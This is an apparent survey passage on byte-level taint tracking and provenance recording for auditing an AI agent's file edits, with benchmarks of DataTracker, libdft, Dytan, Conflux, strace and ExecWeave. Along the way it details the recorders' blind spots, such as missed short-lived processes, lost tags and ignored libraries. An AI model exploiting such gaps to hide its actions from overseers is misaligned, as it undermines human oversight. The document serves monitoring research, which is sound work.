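At each write call, DataTracker logs the tags of the outgoing bytes. It condenses the log by storing a run of copied bytes, or a run of output bytes with the same tag, as one entry. A separate script converts the log to the W3C's PROV format. DataTracker ignores files presumed unlikely to affect the output, such as shared libraries and icons. This saves space but would hide an agent's change to a library.

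Stamatogiannakis and colleagues tried the tool on three small programs whose correct results were easy to work out:

- **sgrep** prints the lines that contain a given word. In a search for "lion" in four of Aesop's fables, only two contained the word, and DataTracker linked the output to those two alone. A process-file graph would have linked it to all four.
- **tricky** claims to look for web addresses in a file but always prints the same one. The test file happened to contain that very address. DataTracker correctly recorded no derivation, whereas a tool that compares the contents of files would have found a false match.
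- **upcase** writes a capitalised copy of each input file. It changes letters by arithmetic, which preserves their tags, and DataTracker linked each copy only to its own original.

In another test, a user combined three files in the text editor vim, containing the words "world", "cruel" and "hello". The user moved "hello" to the top, deleted "cruel", typed "cool" and saved the result. DataTracker linked the saved file to hello.txt and world.txt but not to cruel.txt, and traced "cool" to the user's terminal. It also didn't link the saved file to vim's temporary backup file, although that file had held the same text during the session.

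DataTracker did worse on Python scripts. It linked the correct files but got some byte ranges wrong, which Stamatogiannakis and colleagues attribute to implicit flows. These tests show that the tool can remove false dependencies in simple cases, but they don't provide an error rate for ordinary work.

The tool's documentation, vusec's *DataTracker* (2017), says that it runs only on 32-bit Linux and by default does not track data from standard input, where a program usually receives piped text. If another program piped the contents of prices.csv into the nightly job, the prices would have no tags unless the user had turned on tracking for standard input.

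### Two edits to one web page

Stamatogiannakis and colleagues tested PROV2R on a case that resembles checking an agent's edits. Alice downloads the front page of a website, corrects a link and uploads the page again. Bob then downloads it, removes a paragraph and uploads it again. At the end of the day, their editor, Ed, wants to know who changed what.

A process-file graph built from the recording contains 2,047 statements. It shows which text editor produced each version of the page, vim for Alice's and nano for Bob's. But it also lists many irrelevant derivations, such as links from the computer's network settings files to Alice's downloaded page.

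The start and end times in the graph let the investigator cut the recording down to the two editing sessions. PROV2R then replays each session with the old page as the source and the saved page as the sink. The log has a line for every byte of the saved page. These are the important parts of Alice's log:

| Position in the saved page | Content | Position in the old page |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | > | 14 |
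| 15 | new line | none |
| 16 | < | 16 |
| 36683 | opening quotation mark | 36683 |
| 36684–36700 | data_lineage.html | none |
| 36701 | closing quotation mark | 36720 |
| 36702 | space | 36721 |

The 17 characters from 36684 to 36700 have no source in the old page, so they are the text that Alice added. The old positions jump from 36683 to 36720, which means that her new link replaced 36 characters. (The published log marks the closing quotation mark as untagged but also gives its old position, so the mark is probably a misprint.)

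The new-line character at position 15 is also untagged, although Alice did not type it, because vim inserts new lines afresh each time it saves a file instead of copying the old ones. A search for untagged bytes therefore returns every line ending in the page along with Alice's link. The old positions can help to distinguish vim's new lines from Alice's additions. They skip from 14 to 16 around this new line, which shows that it replaced an old character. A line break that Alice added herself would leave no such gap.

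Bob's deletion added no new bytes to the saved page, so it shows only as a break in the old positions. If position 500 of a saved page came from position 500 of the old one, and position 501 came from position 900, then the 399 characters in between are missing. PROV2R's recording still contains the deleted text, so an investigator can recover it without a backup. An agent's deletion is harder to follow forward because there are no new bytes to tag.

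### The nightly job, byte by byte

Suppose the lamp's altered price, 400, occupies positions 57 to 59 of prices.csv. The only other lighting product costs 60, at positions 71 and 72. A tracker with file-and-offset tags would handle the nightly job as follows:

1. The job reads prices.csv, and the tracker gives each byte a tag with its file and position.
2. The job converts the characters "400" to a number by arithmetic, so the number has the tags for positions 57 to 59. The number 60 has the tags for positions 71 and 72.
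3. The job adds the two prices, giving 460 with all five tags, and divides by two. It found the number of products by adding 1 for each row, so the divisor has no tags. The average, 230, keeps all five.
4. The job converts 230 back to characters by arithmetic and writes them to the price report. The tracker logs that each of the three characters derives from all five positions.
5. The job reads stock.csv, perhaps into the same area of memory. The new tags replace the old ones, so the stock report carries only tags from stock.csv. The same happens with hours.csv and the hours report.

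A search of the log for positions 57 to 59 of prices.csv finds only the price report, so precision and recall are both 1. Within that report, only the lighting average has tags from the lamp's price, so it is the only figure that needs to be corrected, to 50.

The investigator needs to know which positions the agent changed. An editing tool may rewrite the whole file to change one price, so an investigator who had only the write call would have to suspect every row. Comparing the file with an earlier copy would show the change, and so would a log of the edit like Alice's.

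The result also depends on how the job calculates and prints the average. libdft doesn't track the processor's floating-point registers, so it would lose the tags if the average passed through them. A tracker without the pointer rule would also lose the tags if the job looked up each printed digit in a table.

### Tags after the data reaches the disk

When the job writes the price report, only the characters go into the file. The tags remain in shadow memory and disappear when the process ends. If another program reads the report the next morning to prepare a summary, libdft by default treats the report's contents as untagged. DataTracker attaches new tags, but they list the price report as the source instead of prices.csv.

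An investigator can still link the two steps if both runs left a log. If byte 5 of the summary derives from byte 120 of the price report, and byte 120 derives from byte 57 of prices.csv, then byte 5 of the summary derives from byte 57 of prices.csv. This works only if nobody changed the report between the two runs.

The alternative is to keep the tags with the data. Kemerlis and colleagues mention Taint-Exchange, a tool built on an early version of libdft that sends tags along with data between processes and between computers. DiskDuster, which Bacs, Vermeulen and colleagues present in *System-level Support for Intrusion Recovery*, similarly keeps tags for bytes on disk as well as in memory, so a program that reads a tagged file later picks up the original tags.

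DiskDuster marks everything that a malicious process writes as malicious. If a harmless program reads those bytes, any data it copies or computes from them is also marked malicious. Everything else the program writes from then on is marked "suspicious", in case the malicious data influenced it in a way that the byte rules missed. If DiskDuster treated the agent's altered price as malicious, it would mark the lighting average as malicious and everything else the nightly job wrote as suspicious, including the entire stock and hours reports.

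## Influence that byte-level tracking misses or exaggerates

DiskDuster's "suspicious" mark covers a gap in the byte rules, which follow copying and arithmetic. Tagged data can also determine which instructions a program runs, and this can change the output without passing on any tagged bytes. Extra rules can track this influence, but they often tag far too much.

### A branch that leaves no tag

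This example uses the version of the nightly job that labels expensive products "REVIEW" and the rest "OK". The agent's price of 400 again occupies positions 57 to 59 of prices.csv. The table compares the ordinary data rules with an added branch rule, explained below.

| Line | Code | Data rules only | With the branch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | price = number read from the file | price {57, 58, 59} | price {57, 58, 59} |
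| 2 | if price > 100: | no change | tags {57, 58, 59} come into force |
| 3 | label = "REVIEW" | label ∅ | label {57, 58, 59} |
| 4 | else: label = "OK" | does not run | does not run |
| 5 | footer = "End of list" | footer ∅ | footer ∅ |

The price affects the word "REVIEW" only through the branch (an implicit flow), so under the data rules the log contains no link between the agent's edit and that word.

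*Information flow based defensive chain for data leakage detection and prevention* (2021), a survey, found that most dynamic trackers did not support implicit flows. Some recent ones still don't. *Mystra* (2026) describes Shar, a tracker that looks for six types of security flaw in JavaScript packages. Shar leaves out implicit flows because following them takes a lot of computation and has shown no benefit in finding those flaws. That may be sensible for a security tool, but an agent's mistake can do all its damage by changing which branch a program takes.

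### Tagging whatever a branch controls

*HardTaint* (2024) states the usual branch rule: if a branch decides whether an instruction runs, the instruction's result gets the tags of the values that the branch tested. To apply the rule, Dytan first works out where the paths from each branch rejoin, which is the first statement the program must reach whichever way the branch goes. As Clause and colleagues explain, it then keeps a set S of pairs (b, t) during the run, where b is a branch and t the tags of the values it tested:

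1. When the program reaches branch b, Dytan adds (b, t) to S.
2. While S contains any pairs, Dytan adds all their tags to whatever each instruction writes.
3. When the program reaches the point where b's paths rejoin, Dytan removes b's pair.

In the table, the paths rejoin at line 5, so the footer gets no tags.

The rule acts only on instructions that run, so it misses cases where a wrong value keeps an instruction from running. Suppose the job sets every label to "OK" at the start and changes it to "REVIEW" only if the price is above 100. If the agent wrongly cuts a price from 400 to 40, the line that assigns "REVIEW" never runs, and the label keeps its untagged "OK". Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues call these "hidden" implicit flows in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*.

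Dytan deals with them by adding a dummy assignment, in effect label = label, to the path on which nothing happens, so that both paths write to the same variables. This works only for memory locations that Dytan can identify by examining the program before it runs. It therefore misses the effect of skipped code that would have written to an address calculated during the run.

### How the tags spread

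*A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) gives a short Java example of the branch rule going wrong. The function changes plus signs to spaces, copies all other characters, and stops with an error if the input already contains a space. The input is "Hello+World", with each character tagged by its position from 0 to 10.

Because the function might stop with an error, the paths from its branches rejoin only at its exit. The tracker therefore treats everything the function writes after recognising the plus sign at position 5 as dependent on that plus sign. The space correctly gets tag 5, but every letter of "World" wrongly gets it too. This happens even if the tracker follows only the branch that recognises the plus sign. If it followed the branches for every character, each output character would carry its own tag and those of all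 the characters before it, making 55 false links and 11 real ones.

Hough and Bell also tested trackers on 48 text encoding and decoding tasks from real Java libraries, choosing tasks for which they could work out the correct links. Five of the tasks convert characters such as "<" into codes such as "&lt;" for use in web pages, and each produced 36 output characters from eight input characters. In all five, the data rules found none of the 36 real links, while the full branch rule found all 36 along with 252 false ones. Those 288 links connect every output character to every input character (8 × 36). The false share was 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%, the same as in the n-by-m problem for a process that reads eight files.

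The problem can be just as bad in whole programs. Hough and Bell cite Penumbra, a tool that looks for the inputs responsible for a program's failure. When it counted influence through branches, it marked almost all of one program's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant. *Finding Tizen security bugs through whole-system static analysis* (2015) cites an earlier study in which checks for implicit flows found real leaks of secret data but had a false-positive rate of 83%. Many of the false positives came from errors that could interrupt the program, which also spread the tags in "Hello+World".

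### Following only some branches

One compromise is to follow only the branches that matter most. *DTA++* (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) is a well-known example. According to *Sdft* (2021), it identifies implicit flows that could lead to missing tags and creates extra rules for those flows alone. Hough and Bell explain that it selects them using symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would lead the program down a given path. DTA++ then passes tags along paths that only one input value can reach.

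The reasoning is that such a path preserves all the information in the input. If the program prints a space only when it reads a plus sign, anyone who sees the space knows the input was a plus sign. Many prices would pass the test `price > 100`, so passing it doesn't reveal the exact price. A tracker using this criterion would therefore ignore the branch and still miss the agent's effect on "REVIEW".

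Choosing the right branches does not solve everything, as the "Hello+World" example shows. Hough and Bell's own system, Conflux, also shortens the stretch of code over which each branch has influence, and it uses a rule of thumb to limit the spread of tags in loops. They compared it with three other policies on the 48 tasks, using a score called F1 that penalises both false links and missed ones:

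F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

TP is the number of real links found, FP the number of false links and FN the number of missed links. Several policies could tie for the best score on a task.

| Policy | Tasks with the best F1 score | Tasks with any false links |
|---|---|---|
| Data rules only | 23 | 0 |
| Every branch | 3 | 45 |
| Equality tests only | 21 | 28 |
| Conflux | 43 | 2 |

These results are encouraging for text conversion but are weaker evidence about other programs. Hough and Bell chose tasks in which the data rules should produce no false links and the full branch rule should miss no real ones. Every task also preserved all the information in its input, whereas a report of averages loses some. Conflux missed links where a program tested for a range of values instead of a single value, so it would probably miss the "REVIEW" link too.

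### Table lookups and tagged addresses

The pointer rule presents a similar choice. It preserves the tags when the nightly job looks up each printed digit in a table. But it would also add them if every entry in the table were the same, even though, as Hough and Bell point out, the position could not then affect the result.

The false tags can multiply when a table contains addresses. Suppose the agent changes a product's supplier code, and the job uses that code to look up the supplier's record. Every supplier's record contains the address of the same head-office entry.

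| Step | Code | Tags under the pointer rule | Could the code change the value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | record = suppliers[code] | tags of the code | yes |
| 2 | name = record.name | tags of the code | yes |
| 3 | office = record.office | tags of the code | no |
| 4 | phone = office.phone | tags of the code | no |

The agent's edit determined which supplier's name the job printed. It had no effect on the head-office number, but the rule tags that number too, along with anything else the job reads by following addresses from the head-office entry.

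Slowinska and Bos criticised the pointer rule for serious, inherent false positives and false negatives. *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) replied that many of their arguments applied to analysing malware but not to protecting programs from memory corruption by attackers. In *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless* (2010), Slowinska and Bos still objected to the pointer rule but accepted the value of taint tracking in general. Tracing an agent's write is more like malware analysis, because the investigator wants to follow the data wherever it goes, so *Tainting is not pointless* offers little reassurance for this use.

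A tracker's other rules also affect how far pointer tags spread. In *SoK*, Yan and Yin tagged the keystrokes of commands typed into Windows and Linux, then counted the tagged bytes in memory after each command finished. They turned on the pointer rule because the operating system converts keystrokes to characters in several steps. They compared an established tracker, TEMU, with their own, SPITA, which has more exact rules for individual instructions. After the Linux command ls, which lists files, TEMU had tagged 34,923 bytes and SPITA 350. After dir, the Windows equivalent, TEMU had tagged 639 bytes and SPITA 207.

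Because both trackers used the pointer rule, much of the difference probably arose when loose rules for ordinary instructions added extra tags, which the pointer rule then spread further. SPITA's smaller count of 350 bytes is not necessarily correct, because Yan and Yin did not establish how many of those bytes depended on the keystrokes, and their formal checks of its rules could not handle tagged addresses.

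### What Dytan lost without these rules

Clause and colleagues measured how much difference the rules make in two widely used programs, Firefox and gzip. They ran Firefox with one web page and with three, tagging all data from the network, and used gzip to compress a large file, tagging the file's contents. They counted the tagged bytes in memory at the end of each run and averaged the counts over ten repetitions.

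Dytan tagged 1.2 MB for Firefox with one page, 2.6 MB with three pages and 2.2 KB for gzip with both the branch and pointer rules on. Turning off the branch rule lost between 20% and almost 45% of the tagged bytes. Clause and colleagues report that ignoring tagged addresses lost between about 40% and more than 60%.

These losses make a data-only tracker a poor guide to the full influence of an edit. But the percentages do not measure the tracker's recall, because Clause and colleagues had no independent way to tell which tags were right. Some of the lost tags were probably false, given how far the branch rule spread tags in Hough and Bell's tests. The counts also cover everything in memory, much of which may never reach an output file.

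### The agent deletes a row

Suppose the agent deletes the lamp's row from prices.csv instead of changing its price. The lighting average in the price report is now 60, the price of the one remaining product, when it should be 50. The printed average has tags from that remaining price, which the agent did not change. A search for bytes the agent altered therefore finds nothing, so recall is zero.

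The branch rule doesn't help much. The job finds the end of each row by testing the characters in the file, so under this rule its row count could get tags from the remaining rows but not from the missing one. An investigator could tag the characters on either side of the gap, and those tags might reach the count, but also every average calculated later in the loop.

Treating every byte of prices.csv as suspect is cruder but works better here. The data rules then correctly flag the price report and leave out the stock and hours reports. The tags no longer show which average is wrong, but the tracker still separates the three reports, which a process-file graph cannot do.

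Even this fails if the agent empties the file, because the job might then print "No products found", which comes entirely from the program's own text. If an old copy of prices.csv exists, the investigator could tag the deleted row there and run the job again to see where its data would have gone. But comparing the reports from the two runs would be simpler.

### The agent changes a setting

Suppose the nightly job also reads a settings file, and the agent changes include_tax from "no" to "yes". The job contains these lines:

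```
if include_tax == "yes":
    rate = 1.2
else:
    rate = 1.0
printed_price = price * rate
```

Under the data rules, the rate has no tags because both of its possible values come from the program. Every price in the report is 20% too high, but each has tags only from prices.csv. The branch rule fixes this by giving the rate the tags of include_tax, which the multiplication passes on to every printed price. The approach in DTA++ should also catch this influence, since only one value of include_tax makes the test true.

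The tags must first pass through the parser, the code that reads the settings file. *Neutaint* (2019) gives an example from TinyXML, a small parser for the XML format that many programs use for settings. Some of TinyXML's results depend on the input only through branches, so ordinary trackers lose the tags before the main program reads the setting.

Turning on the branch rule for the parser can cause the opposite error. A parser interprets each character partly from the characters before it, so tags from one setting may spread to every later setting. If the next setting controls the date format in the hours report, the tracker may wrongly attribute the dates to include_tax. Hough and Bell quote the developers of ConfAid, a tool for finding configuration errors, who had much the same problem. When they followed branches strictly, ConfAid identified almost every setting as the root cause of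 a failure.

An investigator who knows the program can avoid tracking taint through the parser. Dytan can tag a chosen function's return value, so the investigator could tag the value of include_tax after parsing. This requires finding the right function, and it doesn't solve the problem of branches in the rest of the program.

Settings that turn something off are harder to trace. If the agent changes write_backup from "yes" to "no", the job writes no backup, so there is no output to carry a tag.

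### The agent edits a script

An agent can also change the program itself. Suppose the nightly job is a Python script, and the agent changes the line that calculates each average so that it divides by n + 1 instead of n. The input files are all correct, so tagging their contents would not reveal the error, and the investigator has to tag the altered code.

Virus Bulletin's *Data tainting for malware analysis* (2010) describes one way to tag a program's code. The analyst loads a malware sample from a virtual CD and tags everything that comes from the CD, so both the program's instructions and its built-in data have tags from the start. But the propagation rules in the previous section use only the tags of the data that an instruction works on. To trace the effects of changed code, a tracker would need to include the tags of the instruction as well:

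M[x] ← M[y₁] ⊕ M[y₂] ⟹ T[x] ← T[y₁] ∪ T[y₂] ∪ T[I]

Here T[I] is the set of tags on the bytes of the instruction itself. Any value that an altered instruction calculates then carries the agent's tags, even if its inputs have none. For the edited division, the rule would flag the averages and therefore only the price report. If the investigator tagged the whole script instead of the edited line, the rule would flag all three reports, because the script produced all of them, and precision would fall back to 1/3.

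This rule works directly for a program made of machine instructions, but a Python script is run by an interpreter, which is itself a program. The interpreter reads the script as text, translates it into simpler internal instructions and runs one of its own routines for each. The translation relies heavily on branches and tables, so the data rules alone may lose the tags on the edited line. An edit to a number, such as a tax rate, is easier to follow than an edit to a plus or minus sign. The interpreter can calculate the number from its digits, which preserves the tags, but it recognises the sign by comparing characters, which may lose them.

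If the tags survive the translation, they may then appear in the instruction pointer, the processor register that holds the address of the next machine instruction. An interpreter may use an internal instruction to look up the address of the routine it needs and then jump there. With the pointer rule on, the address has the agent's tags, and so does the instruction pointer after the jump. This shows that the agent's edit helped choose which code ran.

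Security tools often treat a jump whose target is tagged as a sign of attack. Clause and colleagues used Dytan to check whether the target of a jump or similar instruction came from network data, and Dytan stopped all 18 attacks in a standard set. But such jumps are normal when a script runs, and they also occur in other everyday software. In Yan and Yin's tests of typed Linux commands, SPITA recorded a tagged instruction pointer 3 times for ls and 31 times for cat. Yan and Yin confirmed that many of the 90 cases across six commands were real, often because a typed character selected a function from a table. TEMU recorded none because it had failed to pass on the tags.

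A tagged instruction pointer does not by itself tag any output, but a tracker could tag everything the program writes while the pointer is tagged. For the edited division, this could be quite precise, because the tagging would cover the routine that performs the division and stop when the interpreter moved on to an unedited line. But if the agent edited a condition instead, the edit might change which line came next, and the branch rule would then tag the interpreter's record of its place in the script. The interpreter uses that record to find every later instruction, so the tags could spread to everything the script did from then on.

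### Compression, encryption and repeated arithmetic

Even a tracker with accurate rules for each instruction can get the overall result wrong. Yan and Yin define the two possible errors for an operation f by considering every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ that differ only in tagged bits:

- **Missed flow:** an output bit has no tag, but it differs between f(x₁) and f(x₂) for at least one pair.
- **False flow:** an output bit has a tag, but it is the same in f(x₁) and f(x₂) for every pair.

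A tracking rule can neither miss nor exaggerate influence in each of two steps and still produce a false flow for the two together. Yan and Yin show this with a single tagged bit, which may be 0 or 1. Multiplying it by 9 gives either 0000 or 1001 in binary, so only the outer two bits can change. If the program instead multiplies by 3 twice, the first step gives 00 or 11, and the tracker correctly tags both bits. But the tags don't record that the two bits are always equal, so the tracker must also allow for 01 and 10. It then tags all four bits after the second multiplication, including the middle two, which are always 0.

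Encryption can cause the same kind of error on a larger scale. A simple cipher combines each byte p with a key byte k using exclusive-or, giving c = p ⊕ k. Applying the key again recovers the original, since c ⊕ k = p. The decrypted byte has tags from both p and k, although its value does not depend on k. If an agent replaced the key and a program then used the new key to encrypt and later decrypt a file, the tracker would flag the whole decrypted file, even though every byte was correct.

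Real ciphers also mix neighbouring bytes. AES, for example, works on blocks of 16 bytes, so tags on three edited characters can spread to the whole block and remain there after decryption. But a cipher that uses lookup tables may lose the tags entirely if the pointer rule is turned off. Virus Bulletin's *Data tainting for malware analysis* (2009) warns that encryption can remove legitimate tags, and that rules permissive enough to keep them create many false ones.

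Compression programs replace longer pieces of text with short codes, often using tables and branches to choose them. Changing one character can alter much of the compressed file after it, so many of the tags there correctly mark the agent's influence. Decompression restores the unedited text exactly, but a tracker that uses the branch rule may still leave the agent's tags on it, because the decompressor had to read the altered codes to find where the later ones began.

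### Data that leaves the tracker's reach

A tracker can follow only the instructions it monitors. libdft runs inside individual processes, so it cannot track what the kernel does with their data. PANDA's taint2 works on a whole virtual machine, so it can also follow data through the kernel. But both track the main processor's instructions, so neither shows what happens in a remote service on another company's computers or in a separate graphics processor, which has its own memory and instructions.

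Someone therefore has to decide which tags to give the returned data. If the tracker gives it none, the record loses any influence from the agent's write. If it gives every returned byte the tags of everything sent, it recreates the n-by-m problem at that point. Tagging a language model's reply this way would link every word to the entire prompt.

More precise tracking requires knowledge of the particular operation. According to *Mystra*, Shar depends on hand-written rules for native operations, which run outside the JavaScript it tracks. Without a similar rule for external storage, Shar loses tags there too, just as libdft loses them in files. An agent's edit could therefore lose its tags when it passes through a database on its way to a report, even if the program only copied the data.

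## Slowdowns measured at each level of detail

Published figures for the cost of recording run from almost nothing to a slowdown of several thousand times. If a program takes time T₀ on its own and time T under a recorder, then

slowdown = T / T₀

overhead = (T / T₀ − 1) × 100%

A job that takes 10 seconds without a recorder and 15 seconds with one has a slowdown of 1.5 times, or an overhead of 50%.

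### Three recorders on one benchmark

Researchers have rarely measured coarse and fine recorders under the same conditions. Stamatogiannakis, Kazmi and colleagues (2016), in *Trade-offs in Automatic Provenance Capture*, compared three tools that fed their records into the same provenance software, on the same 32-bit Linux machine:

- **strace** works at file level. It logs the system calls that a process makes.
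- **LLVMTrace** works at function level. It adds logging code when someone compiles a program, and this code records the name, arguments and return value of each function call.
- **DataTracker** works at byte level. For this comparison its tags had one bit for each open file, because the usual sets of file-and-offset pairs were too slow. The results therefore probably understate the cost of tracing bytes to exact positions.

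The workload was UnixBench, a set of tests that repeat basic operating-system tasks as fast as possible. The table gives the slowdown on each test, and the last row gives UnixBench's overall index score, where higher is better.

| Test | strace | LLVMTrace | DataTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a program | 3.4 | 1.3 | 2,857 |
| Create a process and wait for it to end | 2.3 | 5,376 | 617 |
| Run a shell script | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1,468 |
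| Run eight shell scripts at once | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1,637 |
| Copy a file, 256 bytes at a time | 36 | 1.3 | 33 |
| Copy a file, 1,024 bytes at a time | 27 | 0.9 | 46 |
| Copy a file, 4,096 bytes at a time | 18 | 0.9 | 80 |
| Write to a pipe and read from it | 59 | 1.1 | 29 |
| Pass data between two processes by pipe | 20 | 1.3 | 12 |
| Make a trivial system call | 136 | 1.6 | 64 |
| Index score (720.8 with no recorder) | 53.3 | 257.8 | 4.6 |

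The index is a geometric mean, so dividing 720.8 by each score gives an average slowdown of about 14 times for strace, 2.8 times for LLVMTrace and 157 times for DataTracker. Function-level recording caused a smaller slowdown than file-level recording, although it collects more detail. Strace was slower than DataTracker on four of the ten tests.

LLVMTrace's average slowdown depends heavily on one test, in which the rate of new processes fell from 7,526 per second to 1.4. The geometric mean of its other nine slowdowns is only 1.2. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues do not explain the drop. LLVMTrace also did well on the shell scripts, but it probably recorded very little of what their commands did, because it covers only programs recompiled with it and does not follow child processes.

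The comparison measured only speed. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues say that strace produces many false positives and DataTracker a negligible number, but they base this on how the tools work. They suggest measuring precision and recall against known answers as future work.

### What file-level recording costs without strace

strace pauses a program twice for every system call, once on the way into the kernel and once on the way out. The trivial call in UnixBench only asks for the process's own identification number, so the pauses dwarf the work. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues had told strace to trace only calls that move data, which this one does not, yet each repetition still took about 0.12 milliseconds instead of less than a microsecond. This suggests that most of the cost came from stopping the program and little from writing the log. Copying a file in larger pieces takes fewer calls,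 which is why strace's slowdown fell from 36 to 18 times as the pieces grew.

Recorders inside the kernel avoid these pauses. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues cite two, Hi-Fi (2012) and Linux Provenance Modules (2015), with overheads below 4%. One of those measurements excluded the overhead of storing the record, and the other reduced it by using an in-memory database. Agent-Warden's overhead of 0.2% to 3.5% in 2026 is in the same range. The 14-fold average slowdown therefore comes from strace's method, and a process-file graph can be recorded with far less overhead.

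In *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors*, Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024) tested tools that need no changes to the kernel. They found 45 collectors in earlier work and got nine running, of which five worked on every benchmark. Four of these, strace, CARE, ReproZip and rr, interrupt the program in the same way. CARE and ReproZip also save the files a program uses so that it can be run elsewhere, and rr records enough to replay the exact run. The fifth, fsatrace, replaces standard library functions with its own versions, which do the logging inside the program without interrupting it.

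The table shows their overheads on some of the workloads, measured on a laptop processor with the programs restricted to one core.

| Workload | fsatrace | CARE | strace | rr | ReproZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling with gcc | 4% | 136% | 206% | 321% | 344% |
| Checking out code from version control | 5% | 71% | 160% | 177% | 428% |
| Small system utilities | 17% | 118% | 280% | 1,378% | 697% |
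| Copying files with cp | 37% | 641% | 380% | 232% | 5,791% |
| Searching biological sequences (BLAST) | 0% | 2% | 2% | 93% | 8% |
| Geometric mean, all workloads | 0% | 45% | 66% | 146% | 193% |

strace's average overhead of 66% is a slowdown of 1.66 times, compared with about 14 times on UnixBench. Most of these programs do useful work between system calls, and Grayson and colleagues set strace to log the opening of files but not each read and write. BLAST spends nearly all its time computing, so strace hardly affects it. Compiling and checking out code are closer to what a coding agent does, and there strace made the work take between two and a half and three times as long.

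fsatrace was nearly free but recorded less. It does not log the creation of processes, so a graph built from its log would not connect an agent to the commands it started. It also misses programs that make system calls without going through the standard library. Grayson and colleagues considered the other four too slow to leave running all the time. They did not test recorders that need a custom kernel, such as CamFlow, or any that use eBPF, as Agent-Warden does. They also left out libdft and DataTracker, so their results offer no comparison with byte-level tracking.

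### An observer that polls

ExecWeave, the recorder for AI agents that merges repeated events, has a portable observer that checks at regular intervals which processes and network connections exist, rather than intercepting system calls. In 2026, Wong and Chen reported its overhead on jobs that write, read and checksum files and start child processes. They ran each job with and without the observer and confirmed that both runs completed the same work.

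| Job | Time alone | Time observed | Median overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 rounds of file work | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
| 4,000 rounds | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
| 20,000 rounds | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

The observer doesn't track bytes, but it slowed these jobs more than strace did on average in Grayson and colleagues' tests, except for the longest job, which it slowed nearly as much. The added time was roughly a fixed third of a second plus a little over half the job's own running time. The 408.8% slowdown therefore comes mostly from starting and stopping the observer for a job that takes a tenth of a second. An observer that ran throughout an agent's session would add that fixed delay only once.

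Polling also misses short-lived processes. Checking every 20 milliseconds detected a child process that lasted about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials, and checking every half-second detected it in none of 30. Many of the commands a coding agent runs finish in less time than that. If one of them changed a file, the graph might contain no process to link the change to. Wong and Chen also showed that when the real process was missing from the record and one similar process remained, ExecWeave could match the agent's command to the wrong process.

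### The cost of starting a command

DataTracker slowed tests of file copying, pipes and system calls by a factor of 12 to 80, and tests that create processes or launch programs by a factor of 617 to 2,857.

With DataTracker, the machine launched 0.8 programs per second, compared with about 2,286 without tracking. Each launch took roughly 1.25 seconds instead of less than half a millisecond. Much of that time was probably spent starting Pin and translating the program's code. A short command exits before it has reused the translated code enough to make up for that time. The benchmark's shell script, which runs several small utilities, took 23 seconds instead of 16 milliseconds.

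This matters for coding agents, because much of their work consists of short commands: they list a directory, search for a word, print part of a file or check what has changed in version control. Building software can start a separate compiler process for every source file. A rough formula for the tracked time is

T ≈ N × L + s × C

where N is the number of programs launched, L the cost of each launch, C the untracked running time and s the slowdown once a program is under way. Take L as 1.25 seconds and s as 4. For an agent that runs 200 commands of 20 milliseconds each, C is 4 seconds and T is 250 + 16 = 266 seconds, a slowdown of about 66 times. For one process that computes for ten minutes, the launch adds almost nothing and the slowdown is 4 times.

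The nightly job resembles the second case because it is a single process. Someone who needs byte-level detail about an agent's edit could therefore use byte-level tracking on that job alone and record the agent's own commands with a lower-overhead tool.

DataTracker also does a fixed amount of work per byte when copying files, because it has to update and log every byte's tags however many bytes arrive in one call. Copying in larger pieces gave it a small benefit, although Stamatogiannakis and colleagues conclude that there was none. Going from 256 to 4,096 bytes at a time tripled DataTracker's speed, from 3.6 to 11 MB per second, but the untracked speed rose more than sevenfold, from 120 to 885 MB per second, so the slowdown grew.

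The UnixBench results are a poor guide to slowdowns in programs that spend most of their time computing. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues left out both of UnixBench's computation tests, the text-handling test because it did not work with LLVMTrace and the floating-point test because they considered it irrelevant to these tools. They acknowledge that system calls account for only a fraction of the running time of many real programs.

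### libdft on ordinary programs

DataTracker is built on libdft, a library that Kemerlis and colleagues tested on real programs in 2012. The table gives the average slowdowns. The first column shows Pin running the program without tracking, which separates the slowdown caused by translation from the slowdown caused by tags.

| Workload | Pin alone | One-bit tags | One-byte tags |
|---|---|---|---|
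| Archiving, compressing and sending files | 1.17 | 3.65 | 3.72 |
| MySQL database benchmark | 1.64 | 3.55 | 3.36 |
| Firefox displaying four websites | 1.68 | 8.16 | 7.06 |
| Firefox running a JavaScript benchmark | 3.2 | 14.52 | 13.9 |

The first row covers tar, gzip and bzip2 working on about 400 MB of Linux source code, and scp sending 1 GB over a network. Slowdowns ranged from 1.14 times for tar, which mainly reads and writes, to 6.03 times for the compression program bzip2, which computes almost constantly.

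Waiting for a disk or a network takes the same time with or without tags. If a program spends a share w of its untracked time waiting, and tracking slows the rest by s, then

slowdown = w + s(1 − w).

With s = 6, a program that never waits runs six times slower, but one that waits 90% of the time runs only 1.5 times slower. Kemerlis and colleagues measured this effect in the Apache web server. Sending 1 KB files with one-bit tags was 1.25 times slower on a 100-megabit network and 1.64 times slower on a gigabit network, where the server waited less. On the 100-megabit network, the slowdown was negligible for files larger than 10 KB. When the server encrypted the files, which takes more processor work, even 1 MB files took 1.24 times as long on the gigabit network.

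JavaScript slowed down the most, probably because the browser produces new machine code as a script runs, which Pin must also translate. Kemerlis and colleagues expect similar problems with other language interpreters. Coding agents write and run many scripts, so the 14-fold slowdown may be a better guide for them than the average for compression and file transfer.

Li and colleagues estimated in a 2020 survey that fine-grained recording slows programs by 2 to 10 times. Most of libdft's results fall in that range, but only with its simple tags, which cannot identify an individual row of prices.csv. In 2016, Stamatogiannakis and colleagues still described tracking each input byte individually at a reasonable speed as an open problem.

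Tracking influence through branches slows programs further. Kemerlis and colleagues report that Dytan made gzip about 30 times slower when it followed data alone, and slower still when it also followed branches. *Mystra* cites a slowdown of 36.7 times for PanoptiChrome, a browser tracker that includes implicit flows.

### Spare processor cores

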